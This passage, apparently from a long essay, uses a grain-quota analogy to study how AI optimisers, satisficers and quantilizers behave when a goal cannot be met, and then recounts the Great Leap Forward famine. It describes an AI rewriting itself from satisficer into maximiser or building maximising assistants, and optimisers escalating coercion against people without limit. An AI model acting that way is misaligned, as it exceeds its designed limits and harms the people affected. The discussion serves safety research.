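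The commenter allowed that a goal can itself be uncertain. If developers make the objective "whatever the leaders wanted the grain for", a poor harvest becomes evidence about what to deliver, and the AI has a reason to stop at 60. Its intelligence then helps, because an AI that understands the leaders' intentions better will make fewer mistakes. But the developers had to make it care about those intentions. Loosemore's self-correcting AI seems to need the same concern, since an AI that cared only about tonnes would find nothing incoherent in its conduct.

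Even then, the outcome depends on what the leaders intended. Leaders who set the quota to repay a foreign loan still want the full amount after a bad harvest. If they set it to punish a rebellious district, an AI that correctly infers their purpose may be harsher than one that only counts tonnes.

Recent theoretical work gives reason to doubt that capability alone helps. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models an agent that maximises a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for what people want. Unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about their wishes, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe that leaves people worse off than a policy that ignored the proxy. An agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can use the same proxy to improve on the status quo, a result the paper calls Goldilocks' Law.

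*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses a restaurant to illustrate how this can happen. An AI values both the number of meals it serves and its customers' satisfaction, and always prefers more of either. If the kitchen can produce many more meals by letting quality collapse, the best-scoring plan may still sacrifice satisfaction completely. An AI that correctly infers that the leaders care about both grain and growers could make a similar trade if it gets the weights slightly wrong. The paper acknowledges that it proves only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that developers are likely to choose one. Both papers also assume that the agent maximises its proxy, whereas Loosemore claimed that a capable agent would see the proxy's faults and do something else.

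### A satisficer with a target it cannot reach

Developers could try to avoid the problem by building a satisficer, which stops searching once it finds a good enough result. But if the quota is 100 tonnes and at most 80 can be delivered, it never finds one. It tries the barns and gets 60, tries the houses and gets 80, and then looks for another method, as a maximiser would.

Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, examined what happens next in a simple model. Their agent chooses repeatedly among several options and gives each a score:

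score = (share of past tries) × (average result − aspiration level)

The agent then picks the option with the highest score. An option that beats the aspiration level has a positive score, which rises as the agent uses it more, so the agent settles on it. If every option falls short, all the scores are negative and rarely tried options score closest to zero, so the agent keeps going back to those.

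In the grain example, the barns fall 40 tonnes short of the quota and the houses fall 20 short. The scores balance when the agent has used the barns a third of the time and the houses two-thirds, since a third of 40 equals two-thirds of 20. The agent keeps alternating in these proportions as long as the quota stands, and collects about 73 tonnes on average. A maximiser would raid the houses every time and collect 80. The growers do slightly better under the satisficer, but only by accident, and the advantage may not last. An untried measure scores almost zero, which is higher than the score of any measure that has failed, so the agent will promptly try each new form of coercion that becomes available.

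Raising the quota makes the agent distinguish less between the two measures. At 1,000 tonnes, they fall short by 940 and 920 tonnes, and the agent uses them almost equally. *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (2024) cites an earlier finding that choices likewise become more random as the aspiration level rises further above what any option can deliver.

Shinriki and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations with eight options, each of which succeeded with a fixed probability that the agent did not know. They set the aspiration level at success on every try. The agent never settled, and its losses, compared with always using the best option, grew linearly. A version that lowered its aspiration level based on the evidence lost less.

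This version sets the new level above the best average result so far. The margin is the gap between the best option and a rival, multiplied by t/(1 − t), where t is roughly the chance of seeing results as poor as the rival's if the rival were really as good as the best. With a gap of 20 tonnes between houses and barns, the level stays at 100 while t is 0.5, but falls to about 82 when t is 0.1 and to 80.2 when t is 0.01. As the agent becomes surer that the barns can't match the houses, the level approaches the houses' average.

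The search then ends at 80 tonnes, with the agent raiding the houses every time. A falling aspiration level protects the growers from measures that nobody has yet invented, but not from the harshest one that worked. It protects their food only if it falls far enough before the agent tries the houses. If the level drops from 100 to 60 after the barns yield too little, the agent accepts the barns. If it drops by only 10 tonnes after each failure, the agent tries both measures, reaches a level of 80 and accepts the houses.

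How fast the aspiration level falls therefore matters as much as whether it falls. Simon thought it probable that people adjust their aspirations upwards and downwards differently, as Chinese governments did with their growth targets. In his example, a house seller decides in advance on a price at which he can certainly sell on the last day, then starts with a high price and lowers it as he watches the offers. A state could do the same by deciding before the harvest what smaller delivery it would accept.

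Some designers have built adjustments like these into artificial agents. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets*, the designer sets one overall target. The agent's aspiration level starts each task close to that target and moves towards the value of the best available action as the task goes on. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* starts with agents that try to bring some quantity to a target value on average. Overshooting is also a failure for these agents, so one asked to collect 60 tonnes has no reason to collect 80.

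It offers less protection if the leaders ask for too much. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes an algorithm that works with a range of acceptable results. When the range lies outside what an action can achieve, the algorithm shifts the range to fit, shrinking it if necessary. If the leaders ask for 90 to 100 tonnes and an action can yield anything from 40 to 80, the new range is 70 to 80. The agent no longer pursues the impossible amount, but it still aims near the top of what it can take.

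### Whether a satisficer would remain one

A satisficer might also replace itself with something less restrained. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong considered an agent that seeks only a set level of expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A maximiser with the same values would achieve at least as much expected utility, because it always chooses the option with the most. So if the agent can rewrite its own program, becoming a maximiser is an easy way to reach its level, and may be easier than working out a complicated plan. Armstrong concluded that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers explicitly rule out this change.

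A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer can succeed only by rewriting itself. Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected 9 paperclips, enters a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and will offer her 10 if she refuses. A satisficer would accept the 9, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, below her target. A maximiser would refuse the 9 and take the 10, for an expected total of 9, so Sally has to become a maximiser before the toss. Another commenter pointed out that an agent able to choose a whole strategy in advance could decide to refuse the 9 without rewriting itself.

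Others objected that a satisficer already above its level has no reason to change. Armstrong answered that it has no reason not to, either, since both courses satisfy it and the definition doesn't determine which it will choose. Someone else proposed giving utility only to totals between 8 and 11 paperclips, so that a maximiser's extra output would count as failure. Armstrong replied that this agent is already a maximiser with a limit on its utility, and both sides agreed that their remaining dispute was mostly about the word "satisficer". Another worry in the discussion applies however the word is defined. A satisficer might build a maximising assistant to gather resources for it, and the assistant could continue after the satisficer was content.

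Armstrong's argument is weaker when the goal is truly infeasible. A maximiser could deliver at most 80 tonnes, so becoming one would not satisfy an agent that insists on 100. The argument applies to targets that only a maximiser can reach, like Sally's. But an AI that wrongly believes a maximiser could find the missing 20 tonnes has as much reason to become one as it would if the belief were true.

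### Choosing among ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a form of satisficing that needs no target, and called a system that works this way a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal, which Taylor presented at a workshop in 2016. A designer starts with a range of ordinary actions, weighted by how likely a person would be to take each one. The system ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction, q. If q is 0.1, it picks from the best tenth.

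The method limits the expected harm from the system, even if nobody has told the system what counts as harm. Let γ(a) be the probability that an ordinary official takes action a, and let c(a) be the harm it does, which is zero or more. The expected harm from an ordinary official is the sum of γ(a)c(a) over all actions. The quantilizer drops every action outside the top fraction q and multiplies the remaining probabilities by 1/q so that they again add up to one. No action's probability can then exceed γ(a)/q, so the expected harm cannot exceed 1/q times the ordinary level. With q at 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times the ordinary level, and an outrage that an official would commit once in a million cases happens at most once in 100,000.

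This derivation doesn't use the quota, so the bound holds whether or not the goal is feasible. A quantilizer that ranks actions by tonnes delivered still has a top tenth to choose from when no action delivers 100 tonnes. It picks one of those actions and doesn't search further. Its choice stays the same if officials inflate the quota as they pass it down. If it instead scores actions only by whether they meet the quota, and every action is certain to miss, all the actions tie and it behaves just like an ordinary official.

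In a coercive state, however, ordinary officials may already do a lot of harm. Suppose 90 of every 100 officials collect grain from the barns and hurt nobody, while the other 10 raid the houses and each cause twenty deaths. The average is two deaths per official. The raiders deliver the most grain, so they make up the top tenth, and a quantilizer with q at 0.1 will always copy them. It causes an expected twenty deaths, which is ten times the average and the maximum the bound permits.

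Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) states the assumption that people who write a goal for an AI may forget some of the ways it could go wrong, but should not leave out mistakes that they often make themselves. This assumption fails for a state that sets grain quotas without mentioning the growers' survival and whose officials often let growers starve. If the state also replaces mild officials with ruthless ones, as the party did during the Great Leap Forward, its officials' ordinary actions get worse each year.

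A similar difficulty affects Taylor's answer to Armstrong. MIRI explains that maximising is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilize, because people rarely hand their decisions to a maximiser and so the system rarely will either. But if officials in some state regularly call in brigades that stop at nothing, handing the job to a brigade is an ordinary action there, and the system could choose it too.

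Developers could take the range from a year without a campaign, when no official raided a house. Raids would then have zero probability, so the quantilizer would never carry one out, however large the quota. This safeguard is much stronger than a falling aspiration level, but a government determined to meet its quota would have to agree to it.

The bound also weakens when an enforcer makes many decisions. Suppose a village can survive losing either its spring seed or its autumn food, but not both. A quantilizer that picks each season's action separately from the top eighth can make losing both up to 64 times as likely as it is under ordinary officials. If it chooses one plan for the whole year, the factor is at most eight, but long plans are harder to list and rank. MIRI noted that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated situations like this and when ordinary actions tend to have very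 good or very bad consequences.

Researchers still disagree about whether the idea is useful. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* suggests quantilizers as one possible way forward, while LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes them as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design. *MONA* (2025), a paper on preventing AI agents from exploiting flaws in their rewards, identifies the main shortcoming of quantilizers as the difficulty of assessing what is "good enough". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that the drawbacks of both satisficers and quantilizers would probably outweigh their benefits, because they restrict an agent's planning everywhere, including where stronger planning would be harmless. In the grain example, one drawback for the government is that the AI would leave the 20 tonnes in the families' houses, and a government that would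 take this food itself is unlikely to choose such an AI.

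## What an optimiser does when a constraint cannot be met

A government determined to get its grain is more likely to give an AI the quota as a hard constraint and ask it to fill the quota with as little harm as possible. This works well when the district can spare the grain, because the AI looks for the gentlest way to collect it. A small model shows what happens when the district can't.

### A price on each missing tonne

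Let c be the amount of coercion that officials use in a district, measured so that c units of coercion do c units of harm. Suppose that they collect

deliveries = 80(1 − e^(−c))

tonnes of grain, where e is about 2.718. Without coercion they collect nothing. The first unit brings in 51 tonnes, the next 19 and the one after that 7, and no amount of coercion brings the total quite to 80. The model leaves out later harvests, the state's other aims and any grain that farmers would hand over willingly, so its pattern matters more than its numbers.

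If the quota is 60 tonnes, the least harmful plan that fills it uses c = ln 4 = 1.39 units of coercion, where ln is the natural logarithm. An optimiser can arrive at the same plan without a hard constraint. It puts a penalty weight, λ, on each tonne of shortfall and minimises

harm + λ × shortfall = c + λ(60 − 80(1 − e^(−c)))

As coercion increases, harm rises at a rate of 1 and the shortfall falls at a rate of 80e^(−c). The total is lowest where 80λe^(−c) equals 1, so the optimiser chooses c = ln(80λ). A weight of λ = 0.05 gives c = 1.39, the same plan as before. The weight is also the harm done to collect the last tonne, so raising the quota from 60 to 61 would add about 0.05 units of harm.

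Now let the quota be 100. The formula for c stays the same, because the quota doesn't appear in it, and the shortfall becomes 20 + 1/λ.

| Weight λ | Coercion (and harm) | Deliveries | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.39 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 2.08 | 70 | 30 |
| 1 | 4.38 | 79 | 21 |
| 10 | 6.68 | 79.9 | 20.1 |
| 100 | 8.99 | 79.99 | 20.01 |

Raising the weight from 1 to 100 more than doubles the harm, and officials collect one more tonne. They never collect the last 20 tonnes, whatever the weight.

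An optimiser would also stop at the level of coercion shown in each row. If the weight stays at 1, the AI uses 4.38 units of coercion and no more, although 21 tonnes are still missing. This result matches one prediction of the view that the goal is to blame, which is that an enforcer would stop if falling short carried a finite penalty. Harm keeps growing only if something keeps raising the weight.

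### Why the weight never settles

Developers have reason to let an algorithm set the weight, because a fixed weight that works can be hard to find by hand. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) trained agents to reach a goal in a video-game arena while obeying rules, such as looking at a marker 90 percent of the time and staying off lava 99 percent of the time. They first tried fixed penalties, with seven possible values for each rule. With two rules, only 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that obeyed both and did the task well. With three rules, none of the 343 combinations did.

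The usual alternative is to start with any weight and correct it after every round:

new λ = old λ + step size × shortfall

A shortfall raises the weight and a surplus lowers it, though never below zero. Mathematicians call such a weight a Lagrange multiplier. With a step size of 0.001, a quota of 60 tonnes and a starting weight of zero, the AI uses no coercion in the first round and falls 60 tonnes short, so the weight rises to 0.06. The AI then collects 3 tonnes too many, the weight drops slightly, and within about ten rounds it is very close to 0.05. At 0.05 the AI meets the quota exactly, so the weight stops changing.

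With a quota of 100, the shortfall always stays above 20, so every round adds more than 0.02 to the weight. Coercion grows slowly but without limit, reaching about 5.2 after 100 rounds, 7.4 after 1,000 and 9.7 after 10,000. The rate of growth depends on the delivery curve. If deliveries were 80c/(1 + c), which also approaches 80, coercion would be over 40 after 1,000 rounds.

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result in work on safety rules for robots and cars. Some situations are already unsafe whatever the controller does. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can slow by at most 5 metres per second each second needs 40 metres to stop, so it will hit an obstacle 30 metres ahead. In such a situation every policy breaks the safety limit, so the correction to the weight is always positive, and the paper concludes that the weight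 goes to infinity. Strictly, the proof needs one more assumption, that the violation stays above some fixed level, because positive corrections that shrink fast enough can add up to a finite total, as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1. The grain example meets this assumption, since at least 20 tonnes are always missing.

The algorithm receives the true shortfall after every round and the weight λ still rises, so an absolute goal can produce escalation even when nobody is afraid or misinformed. But people choose the rule for updating the weight. A government that punishes its officials more severely each time they miss the quota is following the same rule, with the severity of the punishment in place of λ. Defenders of the institutional view could fairly count that as an example supporting their view.

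### An agent that had to stay off the ground

Roy and colleagues also tested how an impossible rule affects a learning agent. For 7.5 million steps of training, they required an agent in their arena never to touch the ground. They then replaced that rule with one the agent could obey and trained it for the last 2.5 million steps. The weight on the impossible rule kept growing, the agent's estimates of how well its actions would turn out became wildly wrong, and its performance collapsed.

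In this experiment the agent became incompetent rather than more ruthless, because the huge weight caused larger and larger changes to its policy. An AI trained to fill an impossible quota might fail in the same way before it learned to collect the 79th tonne. The experiment is only an illustration, since the researchers designed the rule to be impossible and tested it in a single game, but it shows that the growing weight is a problem in practice as well as in theory.

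To fix this, Roy and colleagues rescaled all the weights, including the weight on the main task, so that they always added up to one. This kept training stable. It would not necessarily protect anyone from an impossible quota, because the optimiser's choice depends on the ratio between the weights. If shortfall has weight w and harm has weight 1 − w, coercion is ln(80w/(1 − w)). That is 4.38 when w is 0.5 and 8.98 when w is 0.99, and it grows without limit as w approaches 1. Roy and colleagues also found a related problem in their own agents. While an agent was still looking for a way to obey all the rules, the main task had so little weight that the agent hardly improved at it. They addressed this by making success at the main task a rule too.

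In work like this, the weight rises until the developers stop training, and the agent keeps the policy that the last weight produced. How harshly an AI treats the growers could therefore depend on something as arbitrary as how long its developers trained it. If an AI continued to adjust the weight while at work, the end of training would not stop the weight from rising.

### How close the plan comes to the quota

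Many programs for constrained problems use the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a further penalty on the square of the shortfall:

harm + λ × shortfall + (γ/2) × shortfall²

Here γ is a positive number that also serves as the step size for updating λ. *The Augmented Lagrangian Method Can Approximately Solve Convex Optimization* (Dai and Zhang, 2021) studies what the method does when no plan meets the constraints. Under the paper's conditions, the shortfall never increases from one round to the next and approaches the smallest possible value. Under the same conditions, λ also diverges, because every round changes it by at least γ times that smallest shortfall. An official who saw only the delivery figures would see slight but steady improvement and could easily conclude that the pressure was working.

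Andrews, Carpentier and Taylor (2025), in *Augmented Lagrangian methods for infeasible convex optimization problems and diverging proximal-point algorithms*, proved more with fewer assumptions. Their results cover convex problems, which here means that each further unit of coercion brings in no more grain than the one before. If the step sizes and rounding errors meet mild conditions, the shortfall in every such problem approaches the least possible value, and the harm approaches a limit that can be infinite.

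In the grain example it is infinite. The smallest possible shortfall is 20 tonnes, but no finite amount of coercion reaches it, so the algorithm gets closer and closer to 20 by doing more and more harm.

Andrews and colleagues require two conditions for the harm to settle as well. The first is that what they call the closest feasible problem has a finite answer, which in the grain case means that some plan achieves the smallest possible shortfall at a finite amount of harm. The second prevents plans from drifting off for ever without adding to the harm or the shortfall. The grain example meets the second condition, because more coercion always does more harm, but not the first. When both conditions hold, the plans approach the least harmful of those that minimise the shortfall.

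Suppose instead that each unit of coercion brings in 40 tonnes until officials have collected 80, after which no grain is left to find. Two units then reduce the shortfall to 20 tonnes, and a third would do harm without bringing in any grain. The AI settles on two units as soon as the weight exceeds 0.025, and its plan stays the same as the weight keeps rising in every round.

A limit on the available means also ends escalation. If the state has only enough troops for three units of coercion, an AI facing the original curve reaches that limit once the weight passes 0.25, and stays there with 24 tonnes still missing. In both cases, the AI stops escalating only after it has used every measure that helps or every measure it has.

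### Which requirement gives way

Even the "least possible" violation depends on how the problem is written. Andrews and colleagues show that the method can reach different compromises from different versions of the same constraints. Suppose a village harvests 120 tonnes, owes a quota of 100 and needs 50 to eat. The two requirements exceed the harvest by 30 tonnes. If the AI must leave the villagers their 50 tonnes, it collects 70 and misses the quota by 30. If it must fill the quota, it collects 100 and leaves the villagers 20. If it may miss both requirements and minimises the sum of the squared gaps, it collects 85 and leaves 35. Each plan has the least possible violation under its own version of the problem.

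The effect of an unlimited weight on the constraint also depends on which aim is the constraint and which is the objective. Ma and colleagues make safety the constraint, so when a collision has become unavoidable, an unlimited weight pushes the controller towards the safest policy still available. In the grain model, the quota is the constraint and the growers' welfare is the objective, so an unlimited weight works against the growers.

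A government could reverse the two by limiting harm to one unit and asking the AI to collect as much grain as it can within that limit. The AI would collect 51 tonnes and stop. This problem is always feasible, because using no coercion satisfies the limit. A larger quota would make no difference to the growers. But the government would have to accept 51 tonnes, which a government with an absolute quota refuses to do.

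### When only the full quota counts

So far every extra tonne has counted. If only the full 100 tonnes count, an AI that is certain it will fail has no reason to use coercion. A small chance of success would give it a reason, as it does for the official who searches a village again.

How much coercion the chance justifies depends on what success is worth. Let p be the probability that villagers have hidden enough grain to fill the quota, and suppose that, if they have, c units of coercion will find it with probability 1 − e^(−c). If the government values a full delivery as much as avoiding V units of harm, the AI maximises

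Vp(1 − e^(−c)) − c

and chooses c = ln(Vp) when Vp is greater than 1, and no coercion otherwise. With V at 1,000 and p at 1 percent, Vp is 10 and the AI uses 2.3 units of coercion. If the search finds nothing, the probability that there is hidden grain falls to about 0.1 percent. Vp is then barely above 1, and the AI all but stops.

A hard constraint amounts to making V infinite. The best amount of coercion is then unlimited whenever p is above zero, so better information would protect the villagers only if it ruled out hidden grain completely. If V were 1,000, a one-in-a-million chance of hidden grain would not justify any search.

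### Recognising an infeasible quota

The most direct remedy is to detect that the quota can't be met. Ma and colleagues used the runaway weight as a warning signal. A weight of zero means that the rule isn't restricting the agent, a moderate weight means that the agent is at the edge of what the rule allows, and a weight above some threshold means that the situation is infeasible. They set the threshold at 2 in a simulation where an agent had to move among fixed and moving obstacles. At one point the weight rose well above the threshold. The agent turned away and waited until a moving block had passed, the weight quickly fell, and the agent then steered around the remaining obstacles. A rule can evidently be impossible to satisfy for a time and then become possible again, so detecting infeasibility isn't always a reason to give up the goal permanently.

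Ma and colleagues describe their threshold as heuristic, and the grain example shows why. For a feasible quota Q, the weight settles at 1/(80 − Q), so a threshold of 2 would mark any quota above 79.5 tonnes as infeasible. A quota of 79.8 can be filled, but it takes six units of coercion, compared with 1.39 for a quota of 60. A high weight therefore shows that a quota takes a lot of coercion to fill, which, as Southwood pointed out, is different from its being infeasible. The right threshold also depends on the units, since measuring grain in kilograms would make every weight a thousand times smaller.

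If the AI has a reliable model of deliveries, it can tell the two cases apart by calculation. A plan that fills the quota has no shortfall, so its harm + λ × shortfall is no greater than its harm. Filling the quota would therefore cause at least as much harm as the lowest value of this sum over all plans. For a quota of 100, that minimum is 25 when the weight λ is 1 and 208 when λ is 10, and it keeps rising with λ, which proves that no plan fills the quota. For a quota of 79.8, the minimum never exceeds 6.

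The AI can work all this out before anyone goes to a village. If it has to use coercion to learn how much grain coercion yields, the growers are harmed in the process. A system with a better model needs fewer trials, so people could reasonably expect a capable system to settle for less. But its model is only as good as its data, and villagers have reasons to hide grain from it.

Detecting that a constraint cannot be met also leaves open what the AI should do next. Andrews and colleagues describe an existing method that multiplies the objective by a factor which shrinks to zero when the constraints are infeasible, so the algorithm ends up minimising only the violation. This may be sensible when the objective is to reduce fuel consumption. But if the objective is to avoid harm, the AI would stop counting harm when it found that the quota could not be met. A system can therefore recognise that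 a goal is impossible and still pursue it without regard for the harm it does to people, unless its developers have also told it to stop and report the problem or to fall back on a smaller quota.

### Capping the weight

Developers can also stop the weight from rising past a fixed level. Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) show in *Everywhere Learning* that this is equivalent to letting the system miss the constraint for a penalty proportional to the size of the miss. They cut the weight back whenever it exceeds the limit. They wanted to train AI systems to meet a requirement on every example instead of on average, and they needed the cap because a few rare and difficult examples could otherwise acquire very large weights.

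If the cap in the grain example is 0.05, an AI with a quota of 100 tonnes uses 1.39 units of coercion and reports a shortfall of 40 tonnes. It would use the same amount of coercion with a quota of 1,000. The cap therefore protects the growers when officials inflate the quota, as a quantilizer would. It also lets the AI fill reasonable quotas. With a cap of 0.1, the AI would still collect the full 60 tonnes when the quota was 60, because filling that quota requires a weight of only 0.05.

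The cap has to cover every part of the penalty. Andrews and colleagues mention versions of the augmented Lagrangian method that keep λ within limits but drive γ, the penalty on the squared shortfall, to infinity. In the grain example, the penalty for each additional missing tonne is then λ + γ × shortfall, which still grows without limit, so the escalation continues.

### Letting the quota give way at a price

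Another approach penalises each further tonne of shortfall more heavily than the last. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) use it in *Every Sample Counts* to fine-tune language models, and note that earlier work on average constraints called it a "resilient" relaxation. The system sets how far to loosen each constraint, with a penalty that rises with the square of the loosening and is scaled by a number β. A small β allows a lot of loosening, and as β goes to infinity the constraint becomes hard again. In three small tasks, including refusing harmful requests, they reduced the worst violations while largely preserving the models' performance.

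Suppose the AI minimises harm + (β/2) × shortfall², a formula that differs from theirs only by the factor of a half. The price of one more missing tonne is β × shortfall, and this takes the place of λ. With β at 0.01 and a quota of 100, the shortfall s satisfies

s = 20 + 1/(0.01s)

which gives s = 24.1. The price of a tonne is then 0.24, and coercion stops at 2.96. The AI doesn't need to recognise that the quota is infeasible. It stops because collecting another tonne would do more harm than the missing tonne is worth.

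| β | Coercion | Shortfall | Price of the last tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 1.24 | 43.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 2.96 | 24.1 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 5.10 | 20.5 | 2.05 |
| 1 | 7.38 | 20.05 | 20.05 |

A squared penalty on the shortfall has two disadvantages compared with a cap. It causes small shortfalls even when the district can fill the quota. With β at 0.01 and a quota of 60, the AI stops 4 tonnes short, because the last few missing tonnes add almost nothing to the penalty. It also gives less protection against inflated quotas. If four levels of officials raise the quota from 100 to 146, as in the earlier example, coercion rises from 2.96 to 3.99, because the penalty for each missing tonne grows with the shortfall. A cap of 0.24 would have kept coercion at 2.96 for either quota.

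With either method, somebody has to choose the number. Hounie and colleagues call the cost "user-defined" and treat β as something to tune, because developers generally don't know in advance how far to relax a constraint. Developers can train a model several times and keep the version they like best, but a government can't try several values of β on the same district and then undo the effects of all but one.

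The choice of β is also a political judgement that no calculation about deliveries can settle. If one unit of harm stands for ten deaths, then with β = 0.01 the AI would accept up to 2.4 deaths for the last tonne it collects. Ministers would have to put such a figure in the program even if they would never put one in a decree. If they left the choice to an engineer, the engineer would be deciding how many people may die for the grain. The growers would have the most to lose from a high value, but in a coercive state they would probably have no say in it.

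Writing down the weight β before the harvest would at least make it harder to change in a crisis, which is also the purpose of an escape clause in a law. But if leaders themselves double β whenever deliveries disappoint them, the escalation starts again.

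## The Great Leap Forward: why the state pressed on and why it stopped

China's leaders raised the pressure in much this way during the Great Leap Forward. They eased it in late 1958, after hearing of hunger and exhaustion in the villages, but raised it again in the summer of 1959, and most of the deaths came after that. They began a systematic retreat only in the summer of 1960. Because the same men eased off, pressed on and then retreated, historians can ask what they knew at each point and how much difference that knowledge made.

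### From inflated harvests to record procurement

The state's demand for grain was causing hunger before the Leap had properly begun. Officials collected too much of the 1957 crop under pressure from a campaign against "rightists", the party's name for people it suspected of opposing its policies. On 25 April 1958 the office of the party's Central Committee circulated a summary of telephone reports of acute food shortages in 16 provinces and regions. The reports included 795 deaths since December in Gansu, in the north-west. The political scientist Thomas Bernstein (2013), reviewing Zhou Xun's *The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, a collection of party documents, points out that the officials who wrote the summary blamed local cadres for overlooking the shortages. They mentioned the cadres' fear of being labelled rightists but didn't name the campaign as the cause.

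Later in 1958 local officials competed to report enormous yields. Fan, Xiong and Zhou argue in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (2016) that these officials were catering to Mao's wishful thinking about the Leap. Liu Shaoqi, then head of state, later recalled claims of up to 5,000 catties per mu, or roughly 37 tonnes per hectare, several times what a good modern rice field produces. The actual national harvest was about 200 million tonnes, barely more than the year before.

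That October, Mao expressed concern that 40,000 people in Yunnan had starved to death. According to Bernstein's *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), he strongly condemned officials who made peasants do exhausting work without enough food or rest, and he recognised that anti-rightist pressure on those officials was a major cause of the abuse. He demanded that they correct it, but he would not accept that only abandoning the Leap could end it.

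Early in 1959, Mao compared his party with Stalin, who, he said, "drained the pond to catch the fish". *Stalinism, Famine, and Chinese Peasants* (Bernstein 1984) explains that Mao was thinking mainly of the new people's communes, the huge collective farms that were taking villagers' resources for local projects. But at a party conference in Shanghai on 25 March, he called the shortfall in state grain purchases "terrible" in some respects and demanded a relentless effort to collect more. He thought peasants would not rebel as long as the state took no more than a third of the crop.

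Two other senior leaders went to see conditions for themselves that spring. According to *The Great Famine*, a history of the period, the defence minister Peng Dehuai found grave conditions in Hunan and concluded that officials had inflated the production figures. Chen Yun, who visited Henan, thought that inflated reports from the communes had misled the provincial leaders. Neither visit led to a radical reassessment.

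In July 1959 the leadership met at Lushan, where Peng criticised the Leap. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) describes him as the only leader of his rank known to have voiced concern about a possible famine. Ó Gráda (2011), in *Great Leap into Famine*, thinks his protest was less about famine than about the follies of the Leap's first phase. Mao had him purged, revived the Leap and launched a new, even harsher campaign against rightists. He promoted the campaign into the spring of 1960, along with the policies he had condemned a year and a half earlier. Many leaders did not believe that harvests had fallen. Some argued that any fall was due to lax enforcement of collective farming, not high procurement. Decades later, defenders of the American schools law explained missed targets in much the same way.

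The 1959 harvest came to about 170 million tonnes, and officials who had promised far more had to deliver it. In Shizhu county, Sichuan, county leaders beat and tortured party secretaries, brigade leaders and accountants to make them hand over hidden grain. These men then went home and tortured villagers. One commune secretary announced that any cadre who did not take part in the beatings was a rightist, and death rates in his commune ranged from 20 to 50 percent. In Liling county, Hunan, investigators reported that the violence had grown worse at each lower level of the hierarchy.

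The state took 39.7 percent of the crop that season. It resold some of this to rural areas that were short of grain or grew other crops, but even after resales it kept 28 percent. Both shares were records. Bernstein's 1984 article gives figures for the whole period:

| Year | Harvest (million tonnes) | Share bought, before resales (%) | Deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 195 | 28.4 | 10.8 |
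| 1958 | 200 | 31.2 | 12.0 |
| 1959 | 170 | 45.4 | 14.5 |
| 1960 | 143.5 | 39.1 | 25.4 |
| 1961 | 147.5 | 29.1 | 14.4 |
| 1962 | 160 | 24.4 | 10.1 |

The 1959 share is higher here than 39.7 percent because this series converts the harvest to processed grain and includes some other sales. Villages ate the autumn harvest over the following year, so deaths in 1960 mostly reflect purchases in 1959. Mortality was highest in the first months of 1960, when local stores ran out.

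### How many people died

Estimates of the famine's death toll run from 16.5 million to over 45 million. The lowest is Ansley Coale's, from 1981. Judith Banister put the number at 30 million in 1987, and Bramall (2011), in *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, lists more recent figures of 32.5 million by Cao Shuji, 36 million by Yang Jisheng, 38 million by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday, and over 45 million by Dikötter.

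Much of the disagreement is about how many people would have died anyway. In a population of 650 million, raising the assumed normal death rate by one per thousand removes almost 2 million famine deaths over three years. Ó Gráda objects that Dikötter assumed a normal rate of only 10 per thousand, although the rate had probably been about 25 soon after the 1949 revolution and could hardly have fallen so far in under a decade. He also objects that Dikötter raised Cao's estimate by about half to reach his total, based on gaps between archival reports and published local records. Specialist demographers had estimated between 18 and 32.5 million deaths. Bramall doubts that anyone will ever settle the number, partly because families and officials often failed to report infant deaths.

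### What the quantitative studies explain

Government policy, as well as the weather, caused the harvest to collapse. Li and Yang (2005), in *The Great Leap Forward*, traced the disaster to central planners who expected collective farming to raise yields and so sped up industrialisation. Li and Yang attribute 61 percent of the fall in output to two policies, the diversion of farm resources to industry and excessive procurement, which left peasants with too little food to work properly. Seizures therefore reduced the following year's harvest, but that prospect did not restrain the campaign of 1959.

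Meng and colleagues ask why so many people starved when there was apparently enough food. In the 19 provinces they studied, which held 77 percent of China's population, the 1959 harvest left each rural person an average of 2,329 calories a day after state procurement. They estimated that people needed 804 calories a day to avoid death and 1,871 for heavy labour and healthy child development, so the villages as a whole kept almost three times the amount needed to prevent mass mortality. The state would have had to take 73 percent of the harvest to push the average below 804 calories. The food must therefore have been distributed very unevenly.

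They then compared food production with deaths in each province. Because officials had falsified harvest figures, Meng and colleagues estimated production from each province's weather, soil, land area and rural population, using the relationship between these and output in other years. Provinces that grew more food per head had more deaths during the famine, but neither more nor fewer in ordinary years. Data from 511 counties showed a similar pattern. For the counties, the researchers judged the famine's severity by how many people born in each year were still alive in 1990, which officials in 1960 could not have manipulated.

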